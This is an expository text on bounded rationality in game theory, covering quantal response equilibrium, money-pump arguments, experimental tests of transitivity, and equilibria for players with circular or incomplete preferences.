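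The logit rule also suits the utilities that game theory uses, whose zero is arbitrary, because it depends only on differences between utilities, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. Under Luce's simplest rule, which makes each option's probability proportional to its utility, options worth 1 and 2 have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, but adding 10 to both makes the probabilities almost equal, although the preferences are the same. The unit still matters under the logit rule, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. A modeller who gives two players the same λ therefore assumes that their utilities share a unit, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not provide. Experimenters usually address this by treating money as the unit.

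### Noisy replies to noisy play

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, and they make mistakes too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed the quantal response equilibrium, in which each player's choice probabilities are a noisy reply to the choice probabilities of the others. Players err in choosing their own actions but correctly anticipate how often the others will take each action. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists and that, under the logit rule, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears.

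In Conitzer and Oesterheld's prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains Row 1 whatever Column does, so she cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^λ):

| λ | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.05 |

Row's expectations about Column therefore don't affect her choice here. They do in a version that Russell Cooper and colleagues ran as an experiment. Each player got 8 if both cooperated and 3.5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0. Cooperating thus yields 2 less than defecting if the other player cooperates, and 3.5 less if he defects. Suppose λ is 0.4 and Row expects Column to cooperate half the time. Cooperating then yields 2.75 less on average, and she does it with probability 0.25. If Column expects that, he cooperates with probability 0.22. If Row expects 0.22 from him, she also cooperates with probability 0.22,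 so this is the equilibrium. In the second half of the experiment, subjects cooperated 20–25% of the time.

Goeree and colleagues apply the same λ of 0.4 to another of Cooper's experiments, in which each player could insist or give way. If exactly one insisted, that player got 6 and the other got 2. Otherwise, both got nothing. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player gives way 25% of the time. The quantal response equilibrium predicts about 40%, and the subjects gave way 37% of the time. The match is close, but the same primer warns that there is no general reason to expect a λ that fits one experiment to fit another.

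Noise can also move play far from the Nash equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, two players undercut each other much as the two AI agents did in Conitzer and Oesterheld's example, and in the Nash equilibrium both make the lowest possible claim. When undercutting gains little, players often fail to do it, which makes it less worthwhile for the other player too. According to *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005), the logit equilibrium in some versions of the game puts almost all the probability at the top of the range of claims.

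Noise of this kind cannot raise the probability of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma above one half, whatever λ is. Binmore reports that about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate. The logit rule can match that figure only if λ is close to 0, which would mean that players almost ignore the payoffs. It is more plausible that some subjects cared about the other player, as many of Andreoni and Miller's students did when they divided tokens with a stranger. If so, the model has the wrong utility function, and adding noise will not correct it.

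### Mistakes or private reasons

The same mathematics applies if the shocks are part of what the player wants instead of errors. The situation is then a Bayesian game, in which players have private information, often about their own payoffs, and beliefs about each other's information. Before Row chooses, she learns of a shock to her payoff from each action. Column knows her ordinary payoffs and how the shocks are distributed, but he does not see the shocks themselves. Row then takes the action that is best for her, shocks included. With λ at 1, she cooperates on 27% of occasions, when the shocks favour cooperating by more than the 1 she gives up in ordinary payoff. Her choices look random to Column, although she never makes a mistake.

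*A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) showed that quantal response equilibria are equivalent to equilibria of Bayesian games of this kind. The equivalence requires each player's shocks to be private and independent of the other players'. It also fails for some noisy choice rules, including Luce's ratio rule, which do not come from adding shocks to payoffs.

Interpreted as a Bayesian game, the model keeps nearly all of the standard theory. At the moment of choice, every player has complete and transitive preferences and maximises expected utility. The model drops only the assumptions that preferences are stable and that players know each other's exact payoffs. A player's payoffs change a little from one occasion to the next, and the other players need to know only the distribution.

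The variation may also lie between people rather than within them. *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations* (Liu and Maccheroni, 2021) considers players drawn from large populations whose members differ in tastes. It assumes that everyone is rational, that this is common belief, and that everyone's expectations fit the actual distribution of tastes. These assumptions allow every pattern of play in a quantal response equilibrium and, under further conditions, no others. In such a population, 27% of people might always cooperate and the rest never, and all of them could have stable preferences.

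An experimenter can tell lasting differences between people from momentary ones by watching the same people repeatedly. Telling a slip from a passing taste is harder, because both produce the same choice frequencies. This is another case of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality. The distinction makes no difference to prediction, but it matters for advice, because an adviser should help Row avoid a slip but has no reason to talk her out of something she wanted at the time.

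### Noise that fits anything

By the early 2000s, quantal response equilibrium had matched so many experiments that the economists Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed replacing Nash equilibrium with it as the standard benchmark. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) argued in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a good match proves nothing unless the modeller restricts the noise.

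The prisoner's dilemma shows why. Suppose Row's payoff from defecting has no shock, and her payoff from cooperating has a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The shock averages zero, but she cooperates 90% of the time because the +2 outweighs the 1 she loses by cooperating. Haile and colleagues prove that such shocks exist for any finite game and any pattern of play in which every action has some chance of being chosen. This remains true if the modeller requires the shocks to different actions to be independent, or to have the same distribution, as long as she does not require both. If the noise is this unrestricted, she can't infer anything about unknown payoffs from play in a single game.

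In practice, almost everyone who uses the model insists on both, which restores some testable predictions. Goeree and colleagues responded to an early version of the criticism by stating what sensible noise should look like. Under their conditions, every action has some chance of being chosen, and the chances change smoothly with expected payoffs. Players choose an action more often if its expected payoff rises while the others stay the same. They also choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones.

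In the prisoner's dilemma, these conditions imply only that fewer than half of players will cooperate. They restrict behavior more in matching pennies. Suppose Row wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, with Column's payoffs the reverse, and Row's prize for matching on heads then rises from 1 to 9. In the Nash equilibrium, Row still shows heads half the time, because her probabilities have to keep Column indifferent and his payoffs haven't changed. Column's probability of heads falls to 1/6. Under the four conditions, Row shows heads more than half the time, and Column shows heads with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. Only a sixth of the possible combinations of probabilities meet both requirements, so the prediction could easily have failed. In experiments with similar games, players do choose an action more often when its prize goes up.

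The conditions may not hold when one action is much harder to evaluate than the others. Its shocks may then be larger, and players may choose it more often than a better action that is easy to evaluate. The amount of noise also varies between games. Haile and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate a new λ for each version of an experiment. Some have fitted several versions with one distribution of shocks, notably in the traveller's dilemma. But a formal test with auction data rejected a fixed distribution, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted play poorly across different games. Other studies found that the best-fitting amount of noise changed as players gained experience. A modeller who has to re-estimate λ every time can use this theory to describe play, but not to predict it in a new game.

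### Agents that negotiate with people

The problem also affects designers of artificial agents that deal with people. An equilibrium strategy is a best reply to opponents who also play their equilibrium strategies, but people may not do so. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) surveys many agents built to deal with people, most of them in negotiations, and reports that those playing pure equilibrium strategies mostly did badly.

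One early agent negotiated with people in a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. It followed a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium whose strategies remain best replies at every stage of the game. The equilibrium agreement did not change over time, so the agent never compromised. The people negotiating with it grew frustrated, and talks often ended without a deal. The designers then let the agent open with a more demanding offer and accept somewhat less than its equilibrium payoff. It then scored higher than people in both roles, though the difference was statistically significant in only one.

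In another set of games, players could reveal private information before bargaining over resources. People did better than the equilibrium agent, whose last-round offers were very selfish and mostly rejected. An agent that had learned from data how people make and answer offers did better than both. In a third setting, players could break their agreements, and the equilibrium strategy was always to do so. An agent that played this strategy usually failed to reach its goal.

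Noise doesn't seem to be the main problem in these cases. A person who turns down a selfish offer, and so gets less than she could have, may care about being treated fairly. If so, the designers had the wrong payoffs for her, and a model with a lower λ would not capture the reason for her refusal.

Equilibrium play had its one clear success in negotiation in the contract game, but people also made a clear error there. In this game, two service providers compete to sell resources to a customer. As the customer, the equilibrium agent did better than people in the United States, Israel and China. Kraus suggests that competition between the providers made people accept offers they would otherwise have refused. As a provider, the agent did worse than people because it relied on the customer to reach a goal that was well worth reaching, and human customers sometimes failed to reach it even when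 they had everything they needed. The designers then estimated how often customers in each country failed, had the agent allow for that, and made it more cautious about risk. The new agent did better than human providers in all three countries.

### Patrols against imperfect attackers

In a security game, a defender divides limited guards among several targets, and an attacker chooses where to strike. The defender first commits to probabilities, which the attacker can learn by watching. Los Angeles International Airport has used such a system to randomise its checkpoints and dog patrols since 2007. The United States Coast Guard has planned port patrols with a system that models attackers using quantal response.

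A small example shows how noise in the attacker's choices changes the defender's best strategy. A single guard covers either target A, worth 3 to the attacker, or target B, worth 1. The attacker gets nothing from a guarded target, and the defender loses whatever he gains. If the guard is at A with probability x, attacking A is worth 3(1 − x) on average and attacking B is worth x. Against an attacker who always picks the better target, the defender should set x to 0.75, which makes both worth 0.75. If the attacker instead follows the logit rule with λ = 1, he will sometimes attack A even when B is the better target. The defender should then guard A more heavily, with x at about 0.88, which lowers her expected loss to 0.69. But if the attacker makes no mistakes, he will attack B, and she will lose 0.88 on average instead of the 0.75 she could have guaranteed.

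The evidence so far suggests that this approach works. In laboratory experiments that Kraus describes, defenders did better when they modeled attackers as having limited rationality, whether novices or security experts played the attackers. In a field trial on the Los Angeles Metro, patrol schedules computed from a game-theoretic model dealt with fare evasion significantly better than random schedules that officers could adjust to the situation on the day.

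Kraus also compared the two approaches in persuasion games, where an agent chooses what to tell a person to influence their decision. One agent assumed that people maximise their payoffs. The other assumed quantal response and learned from data a utility function that weighted several features of each option. The second agent did significantly better when people chose between roads, but had no significant advantage when they ran a sandwich business. Kraus's explanation is that people find it easier to maximise money than scores based on travel time. Equilibrium strategies may do better against attackers and listeners than in negotiation because an attacker or a listener makes only one decision, while a negotiator makes many.

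### Learning the model from data

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared behavioural models on data from ten earlier experiments, covering 142 games that subjects played once, without practice. These models describe players' beliefs about their opponents as well as the noise in their choices. In a quantal cognitive hierarchy, level-0 players do not reason about their opponents. Level-1 players respond noisily to level 0, and players at each higher level respond noisily to a mixture of the levels below. In early versions, level-0 players chose at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that predictions improved substantially when these players followed simple rules, such as picking the action with the best possible payoff or the one that could lead to the fairest outcome.

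Neural networks can learn level 0 from data. *ElementaryNet* (D'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that cannot reason strategically. The network combines the two players' payoffs in each outcome into a single number, so it cannot both predict the opponent's move from the opponent's payoffs and choose a reply based on its own. Trained on 366 games from twelve studies, the network on its own predicted people's choices worse than a standard hierarchy with only two parameters. With one level of quantal response added, it did about as well as the best existing network. People in these experiments were therefore responding to what they expected others to do, and a noisy reply based on expected utility was enough to model their behavior.

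Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games with two actions each. They scored models on a scale where random guessing was 0% and a neural network that predicted the frequency of each choice directly from the payoff table was 100%.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
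| One step of reasoning, noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Two steps of reasoning, with noise that depends on the game | 96% |
| Noise and depth of reasoning both depend on the game | 97% |

The large gain from letting noise depend on the game is consistent with the trouble earlier researchers had with a fixed λ. Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences in noise between games to complexity. Subjects took longer to decide and were less sure they had chosen well in games with more estimated noise, although both correlations were weak (0.2 to 0.25). Inequality between the two players' payoffs was one of the features that predicted more noise. The utility function in these models includes only a player's own money, so some of the estimated noise may be concern about the other player.

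The network that set the 100% mark has no utility function, so prediction doesn't strictly require one. But a model with a utility function comes within three points of that mark, and it also shows what people were trying to achieve and where they had difficulty.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, did not fix the form of the model in advance. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score, to search for short programs that predict a player's next move in rock-paper-scissors. The data came from 411 people and several language models, each playing 300-round games against simple bots. The search began with a program that picks every move with equal probability. For both people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it produced programs that keep a running value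 for each move, update it from the points won, and predict the opponent's moves. The program for Gemini modelled the opponent in more detail and also learned from moves it had not made.

These running values serve partly as a utility function, but they estimate how well each move is doing and change from round to round. The player's preferences over outcomes are fixed from outside, at 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The search arrived at programs that use values, but this is only mild evidence that people use them, because the language model that wrote the programs had learned from a great deal of text that presumably included such theories. Wang and colleagues also caution that the programs may not correspond to what causes the behaviour.

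A stronger reason to keep a utility function is that people change their behaviour when an agent changes its own. Azaria, in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented*, accepts that people often don't know their own preferences, but argues that agents should model their goals anyway. Suppose a self-driving car stops on a highway whenever it predicts that a pedestrian wants to cross. If its predictions are based on data gathered before such cars existed, it will predict that few people will try to cross. Once people notice that the cars stop, more of them will cross, and children may step up to the road just to make the cars brake. A model of what pedestrians want could anticipate this change, which can't be predicted from the old data alone. Adding noise to the car's predictions would make them less confident, but it wouldn't show how people's behaviour will shift.

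## Transitivity: preferences that run in a circle

A person with transitive preferences can still choose in a circle if her choices are noisy. Circular preferences are a bigger problem for game theory. A person who has them prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would choose accordingly even if she never made a mistake. No utility function can represent these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. The usual argument that such preferences are irrational is that a trader could exploit anyone who has them.

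### The money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a new professor and a corrupt dean in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank matters more to her than the extra $500. But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more.

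She starts with contract A. The dean offers to replace it with C for a bribe of $20, and she pays. He then offers B in place of C for another $20, and A in place of B for $20 more. She accepts each trade because she prefers the new contract to the one she holds, even after paying. She ends up with contract A again and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

The professor could avoid this if she knew about all three offers in advance and reasoned backward from the last one. If she holds B, she will pay to get A back, so accepting the second trade would lead to A. She prefers C to A, so she will refuse the second trade. The first trade therefore gets her C for $20, which she prefers to keeping A, so she makes that trade and stops.

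The dean can defeat this reasoning by changing his offers. He first asks for $20 to leave her with contract A and make no further offers. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B at no charge. If she refuses that too, he offers to swap A for C at no charge. She would accept the last offer, so at the second offer she is choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between B and keeping A with $20 less. She pays the $20, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

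Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, identified a weakness in earlier pumps against agents who think ahead. Those pumps assumed the agent would still trust herself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. The dean's new offers avoid this assumption because the professor's rational choice ends their dealings immediately.

The dean needs to know which way the professor's preferences run. If he makes the same offers to someone with the opposite cycle, she refuses to pay, swaps A for B, which she prefers, and loses nothing. Gustafsson also requires that the dean know nothing about the coming offers that the professor doesn't, because losing money to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality. Someone with circular preferences may never meet a trader like the dean, but Gustafsson replies that whether she is rational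 shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. This is a reasonable reply if the question is what people ought to prefer, but it gives little reason to predict that people with circular preferences will lose money or change their minds.

The professor could also escape by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that assumptions like this are very restrictive. Gustafsson answers that when the dean makes his last offer, the professor prefers C to A, and her earlier decision gives her no reason to keep A. If the plan has changed her preferences so that she now prefers A to C, she escapes because her preferences no longer run in a circle.

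This answer won't satisfy everyone, because people do keep to plans, and a designer could program an agent to keep to them too. But game theorists make the same assumption when they use backward induction, or require strategies to remain best replies at every stage of a game. They would have to give up these methods for resolute players, whose choices depend on their plans as well as their preferences.

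### Looking for circles in people's choices

The best-known evidence for circular preferences comes from an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, which ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. Each step along the list raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Tversky thought that some people would ignore the 1/24 difference between neighboring gambles and pick the larger prize, but would pick the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last, where the difference was 4/24. Their preferences would then form a circle.

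*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) describes how Tversky looked for people whose preferences run in a circle. He first tested 18 students and invited back the eight who seemed to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. They didn't always choose the same gamble from a pair, so Tversky used a version of transitivity that allows for this, called weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that if a person chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, she also chooses x over z at least half the time. He reported that five of the eight students significantly violated it.

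In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. With a corrected test, only one student's violation was significant. Few researchers seem to have noticed the correction. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober counted 110 later studies that cited Tversky as having shown violations of transitivity or of rational choice more generally.

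Regenwetter and colleagues also argue that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity even if her preferences are transitive every time she chooses. Their example is a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and lets her choose between two of three places, A, B and C. She always picks the one nearer to where she has just taught. On Mondays that makes her ranking A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. She therefore chooses A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. Another student, Bob, has an adviser whose choices look more orderly:

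| | Jim's adviser | Bob's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 67% | 90% |
| Chooses B over C | 67% | 90% |
| Chooses C over A | 67% | 30% |
| Total | 200% | 210% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Violated | Satisfied |

A transitive ranking can include at most two of these three preferences: A over B, B over C, and C over A. So if a person has some transitive ranking on every occasion, the percentages for the three preferences can't add up to more than 200. This condition is called the triangle inequality. Jim's adviser just satisfies it. Bob's adviser violates it, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce those choices.

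Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 data sets in which researchers had compared choices across many people. Twelve fell outside the limits, but only four did so significantly, which is about what chance would produce. In Tversky's data, one student clearly failed the test and another was borderline. In 2014, Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober used a different statistical method and found strong evidence against transitivity for three of Tversky's students.

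Passing the test does not show that someone's preferences are transitive. A person with a fixed circular preference who chose wrongly a third of the time would produce the same percentages as Jim's adviser. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, favours examining combinations of choices made close together, which could tell the two people apart. If each made all three choices on one day, the adviser's choices would never form a circle, while the other person's would about a third of the time.

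Later experiments have mostly not supported Tversky's finding. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), several teams tried to repeat his study and did not find the same pattern. Ranyard and colleagues disagree, based on their reanalysis of Tversky's data and six replications. They used a model in which the appeal of the larger prize changes steadily as the gambles get further apart on the list. The model fitted most people's choices well, and many of those people violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted.

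The two teams reach opposite conclusions partly because they use different tests. Suppose a person chooses between gambles by a logit rule, in which the larger prize has an advantage of 1.5 minus the number of steps between the gambles. She takes the larger prize 62% of the time when the gambles are one step apart, but only 38% of the time when they are two steps apart. She violates weak stochastic transitivity, since she usually chooses the first gamble over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. But she makes each of these choices only about 62% of the time. The three percentages add up to about 187%, which is below the limit of 200% for a mixture of transitive rankings, so such a mixture would fit her choices equally well. She would have to choose more consistently to fail both tests.

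People do often violate a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, must choose x over z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The logit rule implies this condition, because x's utility lead over z is the sum of x's lead over y and y's lead over z. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that found plentiful evidence against the strong condition but little against the weak one. A modeller can therefore usually treat circular choices as noise, but shouldn't assume that the amount of noise depends only on the difference in utility, because some pairs are easier to compare than others.

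### A player with circular preferences

Some people may still have circular preferences, and a player who does may have no best reply. Suppose Row has three actions, which lead to outcomes A, B and C whatever Column does, and her preferences over these outcomes form the same circle. None of the three actions is then a best reply. She may have one if she can randomise, but we then need a theory other than expected utility to describe how she compares lotteries.

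Peter Fishburn developed such a theory in the 1980s, called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. It assigns a number φ(x, y) to each pair of outcomes, rather than to each outcome, to measure how strongly the agent prefers x to y. Reversing the pair reverses the sign, so φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). To compare two lotteries, we average φ(x, y) over independent draws of x from the first and y from the second. The agent prefers the first lottery if the average is positive. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) is the difference between two utilities, u(x) − u(y).

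Suppose Row's three preferences are equally strong, so φ(A, B), φ(B, C) and φ(C, A) are all 1. Let her choose each action with probability 1/3, and compare this lottery with getting A for certain. A third of the time the lottery also gives A, which contributes 0. A third of the time it gives B, which is worse than A and contributes −1/3. The rest of the time it gives C, which is better than A and contributes +1/3. The total is 0, so she is indifferent between the lottery and A. By symmetry, she is also indifferent between the lottery and either B or C. She is therefore indifferent between the lottery and any mixture of the three, so she prefers none of them to it.

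No other lottery has this property. For example, if Row raises the probability of A to 1/2 and lowers the others to 1/4, the comparison with C is −1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4, so she would rather have C. The mathematics is the same as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who shows rock too often loses to paper. The probabilities are unequal when the preferences differ in strength. Doubling φ(A, B) to 2 gives A and B a probability of 1/4 each and C a probability of 1/2. Row chooses C more often because she now prefers A to B more strongly, and she prefers C to A.

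This solution has a drawback that ordinary mixed strategies don't. A player who maximises expected utility and mixes in equilibrium is content with whichever action the draw selects. Row is content with her lottery before the draw, but if it selects A, she will want to switch to C. She therefore has to commit to the result, perhaps by letting a machine act for her.

### Equilibrium without a ranking

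In 1975 Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein proved that games can have equilibria even if the players' preferences are neither complete nor transitive. Martins-da-Rocha and Topuzu (2008), in *Cournot–Nash equilibria in continuum games with non-ordered preferences*, trace this line of work to a theorem about markets that Andreu Mas-Colell had published a year earlier. For an ordinary game, Shafer and Sonnenschein's conditions come to the following:

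- Each player's strategies form a closed, bounded and convex set. Convexity means that the set contains every blend of its members, as the set of mixed strategies does.
- Preferences are continuous. If a player strictly prefers one strategy to another, she still does after a small enough change in either strategy or in what the others do.
- No strategy is a blend of strategies that the player strictly prefers to it.

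Equilibrium here requires only that no player strictly prefers another strategy to her own, given what the others do.

Convexity replaces transitivity, the usual assumption for ensuring that some option satisfies the agent. A woman on a circular path who always prefers the spot a little further clockwise will never stop, because no spot on the path satisfies her. If she can also walk on the grass inside the circle, and her preferences over the whole area meet the second and third conditions, some spot must satisfy her.

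To see why, suppose that no spot did. From each spot she would want to move somewhere else, and by continuity we could choose destinations that changed continuously from spot to spot. We would do this by blending several places she would like to go, and the third condition ensures that the blend is never the spot where she already stands. The result would be a continuous rule that moved every point of a disc to a different point of the disc, which Brouwer's fixed-point theorem rules out. The proof for games applies similar reasoning to all the players at once.

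Fishburn's theory meets these conditions. If Row prefers each of two lotteries to a third, averaging implies that she also prefers any blend of the two to the third, so the third can't itself be such a blend. Every finite game between players whose preferences fit the theory therefore has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Without the third condition, a game may not have an equilibrium. Suppose the first player in matching pennies would always rather show heads for certain or tails for certain than leave the choice to chance. She would never randomise, and the game would have no equilibrium.

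Continuity fails in many games that economists care about. In an auction, raising a bid by a cent can turn a loser into the winner. Philip Reny showed in 1999 that such games can still have an equilibrium when players have payoff functions. Roughly, he required that whenever play is not in equilibrium, some player can change her strategy in a way that would still benefit her if the others changed theirs slightly. Reny and others later restated such results in terms of preference relations, and some of the later theorems require neither completeness nor transitivity.

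A more common failure of transitivity involves indifference. Basu and Pattanaik (2018), in *Nash equilibria of games when players' preferences are quasi-transitive*, point out that most people don't care whether their coffee contains one more grain of sugar, but do care whether it contains none or a spoonful. Their indifference isn't transitive, but their strict preferences may be, in which case their preferences are called quasi-transitive. Basu and Pattanaik give conditions under which games between such players have Nash equilibria.

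As Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, the classic money pump doesn't apply to these preferences, because it needs a circle of strict preferences. Gustafsson extends it by constructing such a circle out of gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between no sugar and half a spoonful, and between half a spoonful and a full one, but prefers a full spoonful to none. She draws one of three cards to decide how much she gets:

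| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | None | Half | Full |
| Gamble 2 | Half | Full | None |
| Gamble 3 | Full | None | Half |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 if she draws card 3, and she is indifferent between them if she draws either of the other cards. If she prefers a gamble that is sometimes better and never worse, she must prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. Likewise, she must prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, so a trader can now exploit her. But if the cards are equally likely, all three gambles give her the same chance of each amount. Someone who cares only about those chances would be indifferent between the gambles, and would have to reject the principle that a gamble is preferable if it is sometimes better and never worse.

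Intransitive indifference is less of a problem for game theory than a circle of strict preferences. A player with finitely many options and no circle in her strict preferences always has at least one option to which she prefers no other. Kukushkin (2010), in *Strategic complementarity and substitutability without transitive indifference*, studies games in which each player's choices lie on a scale, and a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others. These games have an equilibrium in which no player randomises, provided that strict preference is transitive and some technical conditions hold. This result covers players who ignore any gain smaller than some fixed amount.

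Kukushkin also shows that when strict preference isn't transitive, two players who keep switching to their best replies may never settle. In his example, the first player chooses a number from 0 to 4 and the second chooses low or high. If the first player prefers the larger of two numbers when the second chooses low, she still does when he chooses high. Her preferences contain no circle, and she has a best reply to each of his choices. But her best reply is 2 to low and 1 to high, while his is high to 2 and low to 1, so the players cycle through these choices forever. This couldn't happen in such a game if strict preferences were transitive.

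Even without a ranking, we can sometimes construct artificial payoffs. Martins-da-Rocha and Topuzu give each player a payoff equal to minus the distance between her strategy and her nearest best reply. Her best replies then get 0 and her other strategies get less, so the new game has the same equilibria as the old one, and theorems about ordinary games apply to it. But these payoffs don't show whether she would prefer one equilibrium to another. Kukushkin's players likewise compare only their own strategies, holding the other players' fixed, and he notes that it makes no sense to ask whether their equilibria are efficient, that is, whether another outcome would suit everyone better.

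## Completeness: agents who cannot rank some outcomes

A person with incomplete preferences cannot rank some pairs of outcomes. She neither prefers one outcome in such a pair to the other nor is indifferent between them, so we call the two incomparable for her. A person with circular preferences, by contrast, can rank every pair, but her rankings form a cycle. Shafer and Sonnenschein's theorem covers both kinds of player, but a modeller has to decide what an equilibrium means when preferences are incomplete.

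### Indifferent, undecided or without a preference

Suppose a woman has two job offers at the same salary, one from a school and one from an orchestra, and can't say which she prefers. She may be indifferent, she may prefer one without knowing it yet, or there may be no preference for her to discover.

We can test for indifference by slightly improving one option. Suppose the school offers an extra $500 a year, and she prefers this improved job to the original. If she was indifferent between the original school job and the orchestra, transitivity implies that she prefers the improved school job to the orchestra. If she still prefers neither, she was not indifferent. The raise has to be large enough for her to care about, since an extra cent a year might make no difference to her for the same reason that a grain of sugar might not.

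The test doesn't show whether she lacks a preference or just doesn't know it. A woman who strongly prefers the orchestra but doesn't know it yet would also be unmoved by $500. The difference matters to anyone who advises her or plays against her. If she has a preference, she may discover it by thinking or by spending a week in each job, and an opponent can assign probabilities to what it is. If she has none, there is no preference for those probabilities to describe.

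*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) contrasts preferences as states of mind, which are naturally incomplete, with revealed preferences, which are not. Hausman constructs a complete ranking from forced choices, which can't reveal incompleteness.

### Aumann's case against the axiom

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought it described people inaccurately, as other axioms do, but was also hard to accept as a norm. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and others are too complex for her to have any clear intuition about. She may also have only rough preferences. Aumann imagines someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the lottery when the chances are reversed,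 but who won't name the exact chance of coffee at which her preference switches. He saw no reason why rationality should require her to name one.

The standard way of measuring utility depends on that switching point. Suppose the traveller, who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, prefers Bangkok to a lottery between the other two when the chance of Cardiff is below 0.6, prefers the lottery when it is above 0.8, and has no preference in between. The search by halving starts at 0.5, where she chooses Bangkok, and moves to 0.75, where she has no preference. Any number from 0.6 to 0.8 can serve as the utility of Bangkok.

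Aumann showed that much of expected utility theory still holds without completeness. We can still find a utility function that gives the preferred lottery a higher expected utility whenever the agent prefers one lottery to another. But many functions do this, and a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. If we set the utility of Bangkok at 0.7, a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff has a higher expected utility than Bangkok, although the traveller doesn't prefer it. One of the theorems was false as first stated, and Aumann (1964) corrected it by adding conditions.

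Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, represent the agent's preferences with a set of these functions instead of choosing one. The agent considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. They show that such a set exists whenever the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms, given a technical condition on the outcomes. For the traveller, the set contains the functions that put Bangkok between 0.6 and 0.8, so a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam is worth between 0.3 and 0.4. She prefers a 40% chance of Cardiff to the coin toss, but she cannot rank the coin toss against a 35% chance of Cardiff.

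### Experiments that let people decline to choose

Experimenters looking for incomplete preferences have to let subjects report them and give subjects a reason to do so honestly. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked subjects to rank gambles on uncertain events, estimated each subject's preferences from the rankings, and based payments on the estimates. About 40% of subjects expressed some incompleteness, though not often. Incompleteness was about as common among subjects with precise beliefs about the events as among those with imprecise ones, and remained so when the uncertainty was objective. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that it comes more from imprecise tastes than from imprecise beliefs.

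When they forced subjects to choose, they saw more inconsistencies and preference reversals. They also found indirect signs of incompleteness in up to 98% of subjects. I put more weight on the 40%, because people with complete preferences can also be inconsistent if their choices are noisy.

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with real goods. Some subjects had to choose, while others could pay a small cost to defer. Subjects who could defer generally made more consistent choices, when they did choose, than those who could not. Most subjects who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating and seldom by contradicting themselves. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of them better than standard utility theory did. In this model, a person chooses an option only if it is at least as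 good as everything else on offer, and otherwise defers.

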